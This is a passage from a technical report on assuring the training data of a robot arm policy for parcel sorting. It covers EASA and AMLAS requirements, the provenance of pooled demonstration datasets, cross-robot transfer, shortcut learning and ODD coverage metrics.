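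The reply is convincing only when competent outsiders can read the case and somebody has the power to reject it.

### How AMLAS differs from EASA's scheme

Neither scheme sets a numerical threshold for sufficient data. They differ mainly in who decides what is sufficient. EASA, as the authority, checks the applicant's results itself. AMLAS prescribes 34 documents in its 2021 version, but the developer sets the criteria and has to justify them to whoever decides whether to deploy the system.

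One risk of this freedom is that developers without a threshold may borrow one. SMIRK's 93% accuracy requirement came from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it suited their system, but a less careful team could copy the number and treat its appearance in the guidance as justification.

The schemes also differ in how they treat missing records. EASA sets explicit requirements for the data's origin, traceability and protection against corruption. AMLAS has no separate property for any of these, although its log should cover how the developer obtained and processed the data. If part of a pooled data set's history were missing, an EASA objective would be at least partly unmet, whereas under AMLAS the developer could state an assumption and argue that it was reasonable. This makes AMLAS easier for a robot maker to adopt, but also easier to satisfy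 with a weak case.

### Applications to robots

Paterson and colleagues list applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace, including a treatment adviser for sepsis and a wildfire alert system, but no robot arm. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. It uses a goods-delivery vehicle as its example and leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future work. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* covers a system that combines vision, language and action, which is closer to the parcel arm's type of model. But that system drives a car, so the parcel firm would still have to work out what counts as relevant or complete data for an arm that handles objects.

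## Can the origin and version of pooled robot demonstrations be documented?

The parcel arm's data argument had no evidence for its claims about the million or so pooled demonstrations. To supply any, the firm must first know what those demonstrations are and which copy of them trained its policy. EASA expects an applicant to trace every data set back to its source, through any intermediate versions, and to show that it can reproduce each operation along the way. Objective CM-01 adds configuration management, the practice of tracking exactly which version of everything is in use. It includes version control for the data and tools, a controlled way of making changes, and an archive from which someone can retrieve any version years later.

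### Choosing a later origin

EASA allows a later stage of the pipeline to count as the origin of outside data, whether the data is open-source or supplied under a contract. The parcel firm could therefore start its full trace at the files on a download server and describe what the laboratories did before that. The firm would have to be able to reproduce fewer steps, but it would still need to know the earlier history well enough to describe it. EASA does not indicate how detailed the description should be.

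The firm might argue that it doesn't need to trace the data even that far back. For a purchased model that the applicant uses without further training, EASA applies the data requirements only to the test set and lets the applicant rely on the supplier's documentation for much of the training evidence. Fine-tuning a downloaded model counts as transfer learning, so almost all the data objectives apply again. However, EASA's wording doesn't make clear whether they also cover the original model's data. On a narrow reading, they cover only the 2,000 local demonstrations, and the applicant separately assesses the original model's intended behaviour, domain, documentation and any licence restrictions. That assessment calls for documentation suited to the assurance level, so a supplier's poor records would still be a problem.

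### The main pools

O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a pool of more than a million episodes from 22 embodiments (kinds of robot body). Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) drew OpenVLA's training episodes from it. The pool has since grown to 72 datasets and 2.4 million episodes, as counted in *All Robots in One* (2024), so the name "Open X-Embodiment" alone doesn't identify which data a policy was trained on.

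DROID was a single, coordinated effort. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that 50 people at 13 institutions recorded 76,000 successful episodes, or 350 hours, in 52 buildings. They all used the same model of arm, cameras and control software. Each episode comes with an operator ID, the building's name, up to three written instructions, a success or failure label, and a calibration giving the position and angle of both external cameras relative to the robot. The release also includes about 16,000 failed episodes. The team published the dataset under a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows commercial use with attribution.

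Few older datasets are this well documented. BridgeData V2 contains about 60,000 episodes recorded with a WidowX arm in 24 environments. It includes instructions but no camera calibration. Khazatsky and colleagues compared DROID with eleven earlier individual datasets, and only one of them, RH20T, came with calibration.

The newest collections are larger but often come from one type of robot. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) introduces ABC, a dataset of more than 3,500 hours from a two-armed station that costs $8,000. The same paper lists AgiBot World, the closest dataset in size, at about 3,000 hours and 200 tasks. Some developers now label data in finer detail. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes 32,518 episodes in which every frame has a language annotation.

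Size is a poor way to identify a dataset because published counts can differ. RH20T's creators counted 110,000 episodes because they counted each camera's recording separately, whereas Khazatsky and colleagues counted 13,000. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* and a survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), both list 720 hours for MolmoAct2-BimanualYAM, a dataset for two-armed robots, but the first lists 28 tasks and the second lists 736.

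Human review can also cover less than it appears to. *RoboCap-10k* (2026) describes about 10,000 hours of first-person video for training robots. Reviewers checked the captions for 1,000 hours, and the developers used these to tune the software that captioned the rest. The reviewed captions therefore can't independently measure the software's accuracy on the other 9,000 hours. The developers also report the calibration error of each recording device, which would help an assessor.

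Companies also train policies on demonstrations that they never publish. Buyers depend on what the seller discloses about this data, so they would have to ask for records in the contract.

### From the laboratory to a training batch

When an operator at one of DROID's laboratories records an arm putting a cup in a drawer, the software stores three stereo video streams at 1280 by 720 pixels, along with joint readings and commands, 15 times a second. It stores each command in several equivalent forms. Crowd workers later write the task instructions.

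The next step is conversion to a format that training software can load quickly. DROID's *Exploring the Dataset* describes the main action field in the converted version as six joint velocities and a gripper position. But the arm has seven joints, so either the field omits one joint or the six numbers describe something else, perhaps the movement and rotation of the gripper. A user can find out which by comparing the field with the raw recordings, which DROID's team also published.

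One converted version had shrunk the video to 320 by 180 pixels, a sixteenth of the original pixel count. *DROID 1.0.1* is a sharper copy re-encoded from the raw recordings.

Other contributions to the pool come with less documentation. TensorFlow's catalogue entry *io ai tech* describes a component of Open X-Embodiment with 3,847 episodes, and the only metadata it lists for each episode as a whole is a file path. The instructions and camera calibration are stored with the individual time steps, but the path can help identify the operator only if the laboratory kept the original folder. The component takes up about 90 GiB. At that rate, a million episodes would need about 23 TiB, so a firm could afford to archive its own copy of a whole pool.

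To train one policy on many robots, O'Neill and colleagues kept one camera view from each dataset and converted every action to seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. They didn't align the coordinate frames, and the numbers could stand for absolute positions, relative movements or velocities, depending on the dataset. The same seven numbers can therefore make two robots move very differently. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) proposes preventing this confusion by recording, at minimum, each action's control mode, reference frame, units, duration and limits, plus the controller's settings where they matter.

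Developers then rescale the numbers. *REKI* (2026), which draws on twelve of the pool's datasets, maps each action dimension to a range from −1 to 1 using that dataset's 1st and 99th percentiles, q₁ and q₉₉:

a′ = 2(a − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

If the percentiles are −2 cm and 2 cm, a movement of 1 cm becomes 0.5. Converting 0.5 back to centimetres requires both percentiles, so they belong in the record along with the code.

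Filtering removes some episodes and changes others. *ABot-M0* (2026) describes deleting episodes with empty or garbled instructions, machine-translating mixed-language instructions, and discarding any episode that doesn't specify how it represents rotation. The representation matters because the numbers 90°, 90° and 0° mean a 120° turn if they are successive rotations about two axes, but a 127° turn about a different axis if they form a single rotation vector. *All Robots in One* describes converting the whole pool and also finding missing data, as well as documentation so unclear that some values were hard to interpret. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping only three of the pool's datasets, which supplied about 600 of the more than 11,000 hours in its training collection.

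In their own experiments, Khazatsky and colleagues used the first 40,000 successful episodes that had instructions at the time. They shrank the images to 128 by 128 pixels, cropped them at random and altered their colours. Half of each batch came from DROID and half from the task the robot had to learn. After this processing, the cup episode consists of small images, a sentence and some numbers. It no longer includes the operator, building or calibration, which an assessor could trace only if the episode ID were kept with the example. The assessor would also need a list of the 40,000 episodes, because more instructions have since become available and the same selection rule would now pick different episodes.

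### Errors and later corrections

DROID supplies camera calibrations, but this metadata can't be taken on trust. *CtRNet-X* (2024) reports a test on ten random episodes, in which researchers drew the robot's outline where the supplied calibration placed it and compared this with the robot in the image. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average overlap was 0.0186 with the supplied calibration and 0.8356 with newly estimated camera positions. The near-zero overlap might mean that the researchers used a different convention from DROID's team to interpret the calibration. If so, the measurements may have been better than the test suggests, but the documentation was inadequate.

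The DROID team has since called the original calibrations noisy and published better ones for 36,000 episodes, fewer than half of the total. It also released three instructions for each of 75,000 episodes, because the converted dataset contained only some of the labels.

Scene labels also needed correcting. Operators were supposed to tell the software when they moved to a new scene, which produced 2,080 scene IDs. Khazatsky and colleagues found only 564 distinct scenes, so the original IDs made the dataset look almost four times as varied as it was. The duplicates arose partly because operators had mislabelled changes and partly because they had returned to earlier scenes. Khazatsky and colleagues could merge them because they had the robot's serial number, the laboratory, the building and the time of each recording.

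The effect of an error depends on how a developer uses the field. Khazatsky and colleagues' policies took images, the instruction and the gripper's state as input, so bad camera calibration would not have affected them directly. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) proposes expressing actions relative to the camera, so a wrong camera angle would corrupt every command in an episode. An assessor who learns of an error therefore needs the preprocessing code to judge whether it matters.

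Corrections also don't automatically reach every copy of a dataset. The OpenVLA developers warn users that the BridgeData V2 copy inside Open X-Embodiment is out of date and tell them to download it from the original website. Licensing can be harder to verify in unofficial copies. WeiChow's *Open X-Embodiment Dataset (unofficial)* contains processed versions of several components under a single CC BY 4.0 tag. A firm using this copy would still have to check that each contributing laboratory had agreed to those terms.

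### What a workable record would hold

Robotics has lacked a standard way to record the history of its data. *Curate, Connect, Inquire* (2025) found that its data repository's metadata standard, designed for social science, had no elements for the technical history of robot data. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) reported that, as of May 2026, no known study had built provenance into robot datasets.

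The necessary tools are ordinary, however. A content hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the string. With hashes and a few other entries, the parcel firm could keep a record like this:

| Item | Entry for the parcel arm | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset versions | A hash of every file, with its source and date | A correction or substitution goes unnoticed |
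| Episode list | The IDs of every episode in training | Nobody can tell whether the policy learned from a faulty episode |
| Mixture weights | Each dataset's share of the training examples | A list of datasets gives a false idea of what the policy mostly saw |
| Preparation | The code revision, percentiles, filters and random seeds | Nobody can regenerate the training examples |
| Checkpoint lineage | Hashes of the fine-tuned policy, the downloaded policy and its backbone | Test results may belong to a different policy |

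The firm depends on the downloaded policy's developer for most of these entries. OpenVLA's developers publish their list of component datasets, the mixture weights and instructions for preparing the data, so a firm that starts from their policy can fill in much of the table. It would still have to establish which version of each dataset the developers used.

*RoboLineage* (2026) describes a working, open-source system for keeping such records. Before training, it freezes the chosen episodes in a "dataset lock" with their hashes. It then links the resulting checkpoint to that lock, the code revision and the parent policy, and later adds the evaluation results. Its developers used it with three robots and three kinds of training software.

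The system also uses AI models to decide which episodes are fit for training, and humans review uncertain cases. In the developers' own test on 500 episodes of tabletop tasks, experts rejected 194. Before any human correction, the system admitted about four of those 194, while a simpler method that gave the video directly to a vision-language model admitted about 31. These errors show why an assessor should check the lineage record and the selection of episodes separately. The record can prove that a particular episode went into training, but the decision to include it may still have been wrong.

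Similarly, good metadata doesn't by itself make combined datasets compatible. A second survey titled *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of merging positions measured 15 times a second in the robot's frame with commands issued 10 times a second in the camera's frame. Metadata lets a developer detect the mismatch, but somebody still has to look for it and convert the data correctly.

### What a new checkpoint does to existing evidence

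Suppose the developer of the downloaded policy retrains it on corrected data and releases a new checkpoint, which the parcel firm then fine-tunes on its old demonstrations. The firm's records of its own 2,000 episodes remain valid, as do its ODD and its data quality requirements. Its test results don't carry over, because it hasn't yet run trials with the new weights.

EASA sets out which evidence an applicant may reuse after four kinds of change: a new place of use, a new function, new development software or a new onboard computer. When only the development software changes, EASA expects no new data collection or labelling, but the objectives for training and verifying the model apply again. After a change of function, nearly all the objectives apply. DM-08, the final check on the data and the ODD, applies after every change. Retraining on a different pool isn't one of the four cases, but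 by the same logic the firm should re-examine any evidence it had about the pooled data.

Small files, such as those that store normalisation values, can matter as much as the weights. If the firm adds demonstrations with larger movements, the percentiles in the earlier example might widen to −4 cm and 4 cm, so the new policy would output 0.25 for a 1 cm movement. If an installer left the old percentiles on the robot, the arm would move only 0.5 cm. Checkpoint lineage should therefore include the normalisation values, and the robot's software should block loading if they don't match the weights.

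### Repairing old data

Researchers can recover some missing information from the recordings. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) accompanies a release of estimated camera positions for 45,345 demonstrations from the BridgeData V2 family, ABC and RoboMIND, none of which supplied them. For Bridge and RoboMIND, the researchers assumed that each camera stayed still throughout a recording session. ABC's overhead cameras moved between recordings, so they estimated a position for each video separately, and 12,933 of 13,518 videos passed their alignment check. The method in *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* gave accurate positions in 14 of 20 DROID scenes. These estimates can make old data usable again, but a record should label them as estimates and give the method, since nobody measured the positions at the time.

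| Gap | Prospects for closing it |
|---|---|
| No record of dataset versions or preparation for future policies | Tools can close it from the next training run onwards |
| Missing or poor instructions | New annotators can fix most cases if the video survives |
| Missing camera positions | Software can estimate many of them |
| Unknown units, rotation format or control mode | Comparing commands with the resulting motion may settle it; otherwise developers have to discard the data |
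| Unknown operator, unmeasured contact force or deleted failures | Nobody can recover these from the remaining files |
| No record of what trained an existing policy | The developer would have to retrain it from documented data |

The last gap is the most serious for the parcel firm because it concerns the policy the firm has already downloaded. If the developer kept no list of training files, hashing today's copy of Open X-Embodiment shows only what the pool contains now. The firm could choose a policy whose developer kept better records, or pay for one trained only on well-documented data. Using DROID alone would provide 76,000 successful episodes with known operators and buildings, less than a tenth of the number used to train OpenVLA.

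## Does data from many robots represent the one being certified?

Even if the developer had kept perfect records of the million demonstrations that trained the parcel arm's policy, almost all of those demonstrations would show a different arm and gripper, filmed by different cameras in a laboratory or a toy kitchen. EASA wants data that represents the ODD, and the depot's ODD contains one arm, one gripper, two cameras and one conveyor. Only the 2,000 local demonstrations, about 0.2% of the total, come from that setting.

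### What a goodness-of-fit test can settle

Besides the chi-square test, EASA suggests another goodness-of-fit test for simple parameters, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. To apply it to parcel weight, a tester works out what share of the sample lies below each weight, compares this with the share the ODD prescribes, and finds the largest gap. If the sample is representative and its n examples are independent, the gap will exceed about

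1.36 / √n

only one time in twenty. This allows a gap of 3 percentage points for 2,000 demonstrations and 0.14 points for a million.

The pool would easily fail a test of representativeness. If half the depot's parcels weigh less than a kilogram and 90% of the objects in the pool do, the gap between the two distributions is at least 40 percentage points. A test on the type of arm wouldn't need a calculation, because the ODD gives every arm except the one being certified a probability of zero.

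But failing the test shows only that the pool differs from the depot. With a million examples, the pool would probably fail even if the true difference were only half a point, which is unlikely to matter. A large difference may be harmless too. A demonstration of another arm lifting a cup contains no parcel, but a network may still learn from it how to approach an object or what "left" means. The test compares inputs and doesn't measure how training on them affects the policy, so the firm needs experiments to find out whether the pool helps.

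Both kinds of data also have a source of bias on EASA's list of data errors. The pooled demonstrations come from the wrong cameras, and the local ones all come from a single source, the depot.

### How one network learns from many bodies

O'Neill and colleagues used the simplest arrangement, the same seven-number action for every robot. They rescaled each dataset's actions separately, then divided the range of each number into 256 bins, and the policy chooses a bin for each number. If one robot's range covers 4 cm and another's covers 20 cm, a step of one bin moves the gripper about 0.16 mm on the first robot and 0.8 mm on the second.

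A robot with two arms needs more than seven numbers, so a developer can reserve, say, 14 slots for every robot, pad the unused ones with zeros for robots with one arm, and leave the padding out of the training loss. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, describe another approach, in which robots share most of the network but each kind has its own output layers. Developers can also add an embodiment token, a learned label that identifies the robot, to the input. This helps the network distinguish the movements of different robots. However, the parcel arm's label would be new, so the network would have to learn it from the firm's 2,000 demonstrations.

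None of these techniques changes what the camera records. According to *UniLatent* (2026), robots given the same command can differ in their silhouettes, in which parts of the scene they block from view and in how their contact with an object looks, even when they share an action format. *Latent Policy Steering* (2026) warns that mismatched actions and joint readings can also lead a network to learn features specific to each robot, which transfer poorly to a new one.

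Normalisation looks like a minor detail, but it can change which data dominates training. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, demonstrated this with two sets of demonstrations from BridgeData V2. They kept the real actions in one set and replaced the actions in the other with random numbers. They then ran an algorithm that gives more weight to data on which the policy performs badly. The random set should get little weight because it contains nothing to learn. When the researchers scaled the real actions to lie between −1 and 1, the random set got 94.3% of the weight. The real actions were smaller on average, so errors on them counted for less. The researchers then converted each real action a using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its dataset:

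a′ = (a − μ) / σ

This gave both sets the same average and spread, and the random set's weight fell to 15.8%.

### Mixture weights

A dataset's mixture weight, its share of the training examples, can differ greatly from its share of the files. If the parcel firm trained on the pool and its own data together, and gave its own data a weight of 5%, each local demonstration would appear about 26 times as often as a pooled one. In the fine-tuning stage the firm actually used, the local weight is 100%. The local data's 0.2% share of the files is therefore a poor measure of its influence on the policy. Any comparison between the pool and the ODD should use the weighted data.

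Developers have often set these weights by judgement. Hejna and colleagues report that OpenVLA's developers chose datasets and weights partly by how interesting the data seemed. Their own method, Re-Mix, calculates the weights. It begins by training a reference policy on data in proportion to its size, and stops before that policy memorises any dataset. A new policy then trains while the algorithm adjusts the weights α to solve

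min over θ, max over α: Σ αᵢ [Lᵢ(π_θ) − Lᵢ(π_ref)]

Here Lᵢ is the average loss on dataset i. The difference in brackets is large when the new policy does worse than the reference policy, so the algorithm raises the weight of datasets from which the policy can still learn. Datasets that are easy for both policies, or impossible for both, get less weight. The developer averages the weights over the run and uses the averages to train the final policy.

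Hejna and colleagues applied this to eleven datasets from Open X-Embodiment with about 350,000 demonstrations:

| Dataset | Share by size | Weight chosen by experts | Weight from Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Bridge | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| Seven others | 8.1% | 16.4% | 9.3% |

Robots collected the Kuka data autonomously, so its actions may be of lower quality. On two real arms, policies trained with the Re-Mix weights outperformed those trained on data sampled in proportion to dataset size by 38% on average, and those trained with the experts' weights by 32%. The researchers then cut the data to a quarter, using each set of weights to decide what to keep. The average success rate was 82.5% with Re-Mix, 52.5% with the experts' weights and 37.5% with proportional sampling. Each figure comes from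 only 40 trials, but the differences are large.

These results show that the composition of a pool matters, but a high weight doesn't mean that a dataset resembles the depot. Re-Mix sets the weights for good performance across all the datasets and uses no information about the target task. Hejna and colleagues also found that it gives more weight to datasets with unusual action distributions, such as Toto, which they say isn't necessarily desirable.

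The researchers' preparations for the trials are just as relevant to the parcel firm, because having the right model of arm in the pool did not remove the need for data from the actual installation. Policies trained only on the pool failed on the researchers' own set-ups, even though the pool included both types of arm. The policies worked only after the researchers added 25 local demonstrations for each of three tasks, at a weight of 5%.

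### How well skills transfer to a new robot

The case for pooling data from different robots began with O'Neill and colleagues, who trained policies on data from nine kinds of robot arm. They found positive transfer, meaning that a policy trained with other robots' data could outperform one trained only on data from the test set-up. Later results are less consistent. Sridhar and colleagues note that pooled policies often perform no better than policies trained on the target robot's data alone.

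Their own simulation study separates some of the causes. They pretrained policies on kitchen tasks performed by three source robots, using 300 or 1,000 demonstrations per robot per task. They then adapted each policy to a target robot, using the earlier data and 50 demonstrations per task from that robot. All the robots used the same action format and controller, and every evaluation used the same camera view and 100 trials. Two of the target robots, a Jaco arm and a Panda arm, had a gripper that two of the source robots also had. The third was a Panda with its original gripper, which was absent from the pretraining data.

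The researchers also had some policies predict extra information, such as the path the gripper would take across the image. This path looks similar whichever arm carries the gripper, so predicting it helps connect demonstrations from different robots. With these extra predictions, the Panda and Jaco with the familiar gripper often did as well after pretraining on 3,000 demonstrations per task from other robots as after pretraining on 900 from their own type. The Panda with the unfamiliar gripper did much worse with other robots' demonstrations than with its own. The arm was the same, so the change of gripper was enough to weaken the transfer.

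Data from other robots can be less useful than the robot's own data and still improve its policy, so that result isn't evidence of negative transfer, in which extra data makes a policy worse. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that current methods improve transfer but still struggle when the target robot differs greatly from those in training.

### Shortcuts between datasets

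Pooling data from many robots can also teach a policy the wrong behavior. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment in a simulator that reproduces some of its scenes. When given the instruction "put the spoon on the towel", a task from the Bridge dataset, all three policies consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in the RT-1 dataset.

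The explanation they propose is shortcut learning, in which a policy relies on features that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose one laboratory films only spoons from the left and another films only cans from the right. A network can then predict the right action from the camera angle and ignore the instruction. For two equally weighted datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, Xing and colleagues derive the strength of the link between task and viewpoint:

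Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, measured as entropy in bits. Ī is 1 when the viewpoint completely determines the task and 0 when it gives no information about it. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints per dataset, C is 8 and Ī falls to one third. Ī doesn't reach zero because the viewpoint still shows which dataset an episode came from, which narrows down the task.

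The derivation assumes that task and viewpoint are independent within each dataset, which is only approximately true of real datasets. Still, the real pool has the features that make shortcuts likely. Xing and colleagues examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment and found that their images form separate clusters with little overlap. By their measure, even DROID was several orders of magnitude less varied than common image datasets, but the measure uses only the first image of each episode, so it misses variety in the movements.

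They also produced a shortcut on a real arm. They took π0, a VLA policy already pretrained on a large pool of data, and fine-tuned it on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. Then they gave the policy each instruction with the other task's camera view. People scored how far the policy followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success with swapped pairings |
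|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, each with its own viewpoint | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| The same two tasks, plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Pretraining on a large pool didn't prevent π0 from learning a shortcut from its fine-tuning data, so the parcel firm has to check its own demonstrations too. Suppose its staff recorded equal numbers of episodes for each bin, but recorded all the left-bin episodes in the morning and all the right-bin episodes in the evening. If the ODD prescribes equal shares of each bin and each light, both parameters would pass a goodness-of-fit test, but the policy could learn to choose the bin by the light. Only checking the two parameters together would reveal this. EASA asks applicants to evaluate the trained model over every pair of ODD parameters, which would catch the shortcut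 if the destination bin is one of them.

More environments don't always make a policy more robust. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task a different viewpoint. The policy's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. By the same reasoning, pooled data from 500 rooms would do little to make a policy robust if each room had its own task. A developer who claims that many environments make a policy robust should show that the same tasks recur across them.

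Xing and colleagues report that the developers of two recent policies, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided the public Open X-Embodiment dataset. They instead used controlled collections in which some factors stay fixed and others vary systematically. This fits the shortcut explanation, although the companies may have had other reasons to collect their own data.

The Coke-can result suggests negative transfer, but proving it would require training the same policies without the RT-1 data. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which features policies trained on the full pool rely on, so an assessor can't yet ask for a list of a pool's shortcuts to check.

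### Training data or a starting point?

The firm could argue that only data from the target robot has to be representative. The pool would then count as initialisation, which sets the weights before training begins. EASA lists the initialisation strategy among its requirements for the training process, separately from its requirements for data. Many networks start from random numbers, which no one expects to represent the conditions of use. On this view, the firm should show that its 2,000 demonstrations fit the ODD and that the finished policy performs well on independent test data from the depot.

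This argument is right about which data should support the claim of representativeness. The pool can't support a claim about the depot, and the failure of pool-only policies in Re-Mix shows how much policies depend on local data. But the comparison with random numbers is weak, because a pretrained policy might tend to reach for a drink can, while one that starts from random weights has no such tendency. The 2,000 demonstrations cover at most 13% of the combinations in the ODD. In the rest, the policy has to extrapolate, and its behaviour may depend on what it learned from other robots.

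The opposing position is that the pool needs its own justification because it can introduce unwanted behaviour. EASA's rules for transfer learning support this. Under objective RU-02, the applicant analyses the functions of the original model to confirm that they suit the new system. Under RU-03, it identifies the functions it won't use and prepares to deactivate them. Deactivation is practical when a product has separate modules, but a VLA policy has no separate function to switch off. Restricting the arm to approved instructions may not be enough, because the policies that went for the Coke can had received an ordinary instruction. Limits on where the arm can move would help more, because they apply whatever the policy does.

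The second position is more convincing on safety grounds, but its justification should show that the pool is relevant and doesn't cause the finished policy to behave unacceptably, rather than try to show that the pool is representative. Testing the policy can provide some of this evidence. The MLEAP Consortium bases its assessment of data on both the ODD and the trained model. It includes the model because the model's behaviour can reveal biases in the data.

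The firm could train a second policy with the same design on its 2,000 demonstrations alone, then run both on the same parcels. If the pretrained policy dropped fewer parcels and made no new kinds of error, the firm would have direct evidence that the pool helps in its depot. It could also swap pairings, for example by giving evening instructions in morning light. These tests would be good at finding common problems, but rare ones are harder to find. To show with 95% confidence that the arm meets its limit of one drop in 10,000 picks, the firm would need about 30,000 independent picks without a drop, which would take three days at the depot's normal volume.

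### Changing the gripper or the camera

A similar problem arises when the robot changes after approval. Two of EASA's four kinds of change are relevant. In a change of installation, the model does the same job in a different domain, as when a function approved for one airport moves to another. In a change of application, it does a new job. EASA's example is an aircraft-detection model that has to start detecting drones.

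After a change of installation, the applicant reviews the ranges of the ODD parameters but shouldn't need to add new parameters. It can keep its data quality requirements and the description of the model's design. It still has to collect, label, prepare and verify data for the new domain, and most of the objectives for training and testing the model apply again. After a change of application, the ODD may need new parameters, and the applicant also reconsiders the data quality requirements and the model's design.

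Neither case quite fits a new gripper or camera. The arm still sorts parcels in the same depot, but the policy's images or the effects of its commands have changed. The closest equivalents for the parcel arm would be these:

| Change | Closest case | What the firm would reopen | What it could probably keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same arm moves to a second depot | Installation | ODD ranges, data from the new site, tests of the policy | Data quality requirements, model design |
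| A new camera replaces the one above the belt | Between the two | Camera parameters in the ODD, image requirements, recordings, tests | Requirements for parcels and instructions |
| A new gripper replaces the old one | Nearer to application | ODD parameters for grasping, action format and scaling, demonstrations, tests | Requirements for lighting and parcel mix |
| The arm starts opening parcels | Application | Nearly everything | Records of the original data |

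A replacement camera of the same model in the same position might need only a short check that its images match the old ones. Moving the camera by 20 cm could matter more than replacing it, because every parcel would appear in a different place in the image. The firm should therefore specify in the ODD, from the start, a range of camera positions that its data covers.

A new gripper affects more of the evidence. It looks different in the wrist camera's images, hides different parts of the parcel and may grip at another point. A command to close it halfway may leave a different gap. The results from Sridhar and colleagues give the firm good reason not to assume that the old policy will work with it. The 2,000 local demonstrations would no longer represent the robot being certified, although they were recorded in the right depot. The firm could still use them for training if it justified doing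 so, as it must for the pool, but it would have to record new data to support its claim of representativeness and for its test set.

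## How can coverage be measured across images, instructions and robot state?

Each time the parcel firm records new data, for example for a replacement gripper or a second depot, it has to show again how much of the ODD the data covers. A coverage metric expresses this as a number, but the same 2,000 demonstrations can score almost 0% on one metric and 100% on another.

### Counting cells

EASA's *Concept Paper* suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes, which are boxes with one side for each parameter. The firm splits every parameter into bands, assigns each episode to the box that matches its conditions, and counts the episodes in each box:

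coverage = boxes with at least one episode / boxes that can occur

The denominator leaves out impossible combinations, such as direct sunlight on the belt at midnight.

Suppose the firm expands its ODD from six parameters to twelve, with five bands each. This gives 5¹², or 244,140,625, boxes, and 2,000 demonstrations can cover at most 0.0008% of them. With three bands per parameter, there would be only 531,441 boxes, and the same demonstrations could cover almost 0.4%. The score would be hundreds of times higher without any new data. EASA wants the width of the bands to follow from the granularity each parameter requires, so the firm should justify its bands before it calculates coverage. A band is too wide if the policy behaves differently at its two ends.

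### Covering a few parameters at a time

Nobody can fill 244 million boxes with demonstrations. Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings, and they often settle for covering every combination of two or three settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long promoted this approach, called combinatorial testing, on the grounds that most known software faults depend on only a few settings at once. The score for combinations of t parameters is

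t-way coverage = t-way combinations in the data / t-way combinations that can occur

There are 66 ways to choose two parameters from twelve, and each choice has 25 combinations of bands. An episode has a value for all twelve parameters, so it covers 66 of these combinations at once. This is why the number of episodes needed falls so sharply:

| Combinations of | Number to cover | Fewest episodes that could cover them |
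|---|---|---|
| Two parameters | 1,650 | More than 25 |
| Three parameters | 27,500 | At least 125 |
| All twelve parameters | 244,140,625 | 244,140,625 |

In objectives LM-16 (for the trained model) and IMP-12 (for the finished component), EASA asks applicants to evaluate performance over "all pairs of ODD parameters". A data set that contains every pair therefore doesn't meet either objective by itself. The wording is also unclear about whether applicants have to test all 1,650 pairs of values or only report results for the 66 pairs of parameters. The stricter reading is more useful because an arm could drop most shiny bags in dim light and still have a respectable average over all surfaces and all lighting.

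Testing a pair of values once reveals little about its failure rate. If the firm spreads 200 test episodes evenly, each pair gets eight. Eight picks without a drop rule out only failure rates above about 31%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 5% for a given pair, the firm would need 59 picks without a drop. Doing this for every pair would take at least 1,475 test episodes.

A set of episodes that covers every pair of conditions can also miss faults that depend on three. With 40 episodes, it could include at most 8,800 of the 27,500 three-way combinations, or 32%. If the arm fails only with shiny bags in low sun at the left edge of the belt, such a set would probably not reveal the fault.

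If the firm's 2,000 demonstrations were spread evenly and at random over the ODD, they would almost certainly contain every pair and three-way combination, and about 96% of the four-way ones. But staff don't record at random. If they record all the left-bin episodes in the morning, for example, the pair "left bin, evening light" is missing, and a pairwise count shows the gap. Finding such habits is probably the best use of the metric.

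Testers can use the same counts to compare two data sets:

coverage difference = pairs in the test set that are absent from the training set / pairs in the test set

If the test set contains 1,200 pairs and the training set lacks 60 of them, the difference is 5%. If the difference is zero, the firm cannot use a good test result to judge performance on unfamiliar pairs, because the test set contains none. Swapping the two sets in the formula gives the share of training pairs missing from the test set. The firm can calculate either figure for its own data, but not for most of the pool, since few laboratories recorded the light level or the weight of the objects.

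Testing only small combinations of conditions is harder to justify for a neural network than for a program. A fault in a program often lies in a branch that depends on two or three settings, whereas a network's output can depend on every pixel. Two images in the same box can differ in thousands of ways that the ODD doesn't list.

### Measuring images directly

Other methods start from the images themselves. A network can turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that images the network treats as similar have similar lists. A tester can then measure how far a new image x is from the nearest image s in the training set S:

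d(x) = min over s in S of ‖e(x) − e(s)‖

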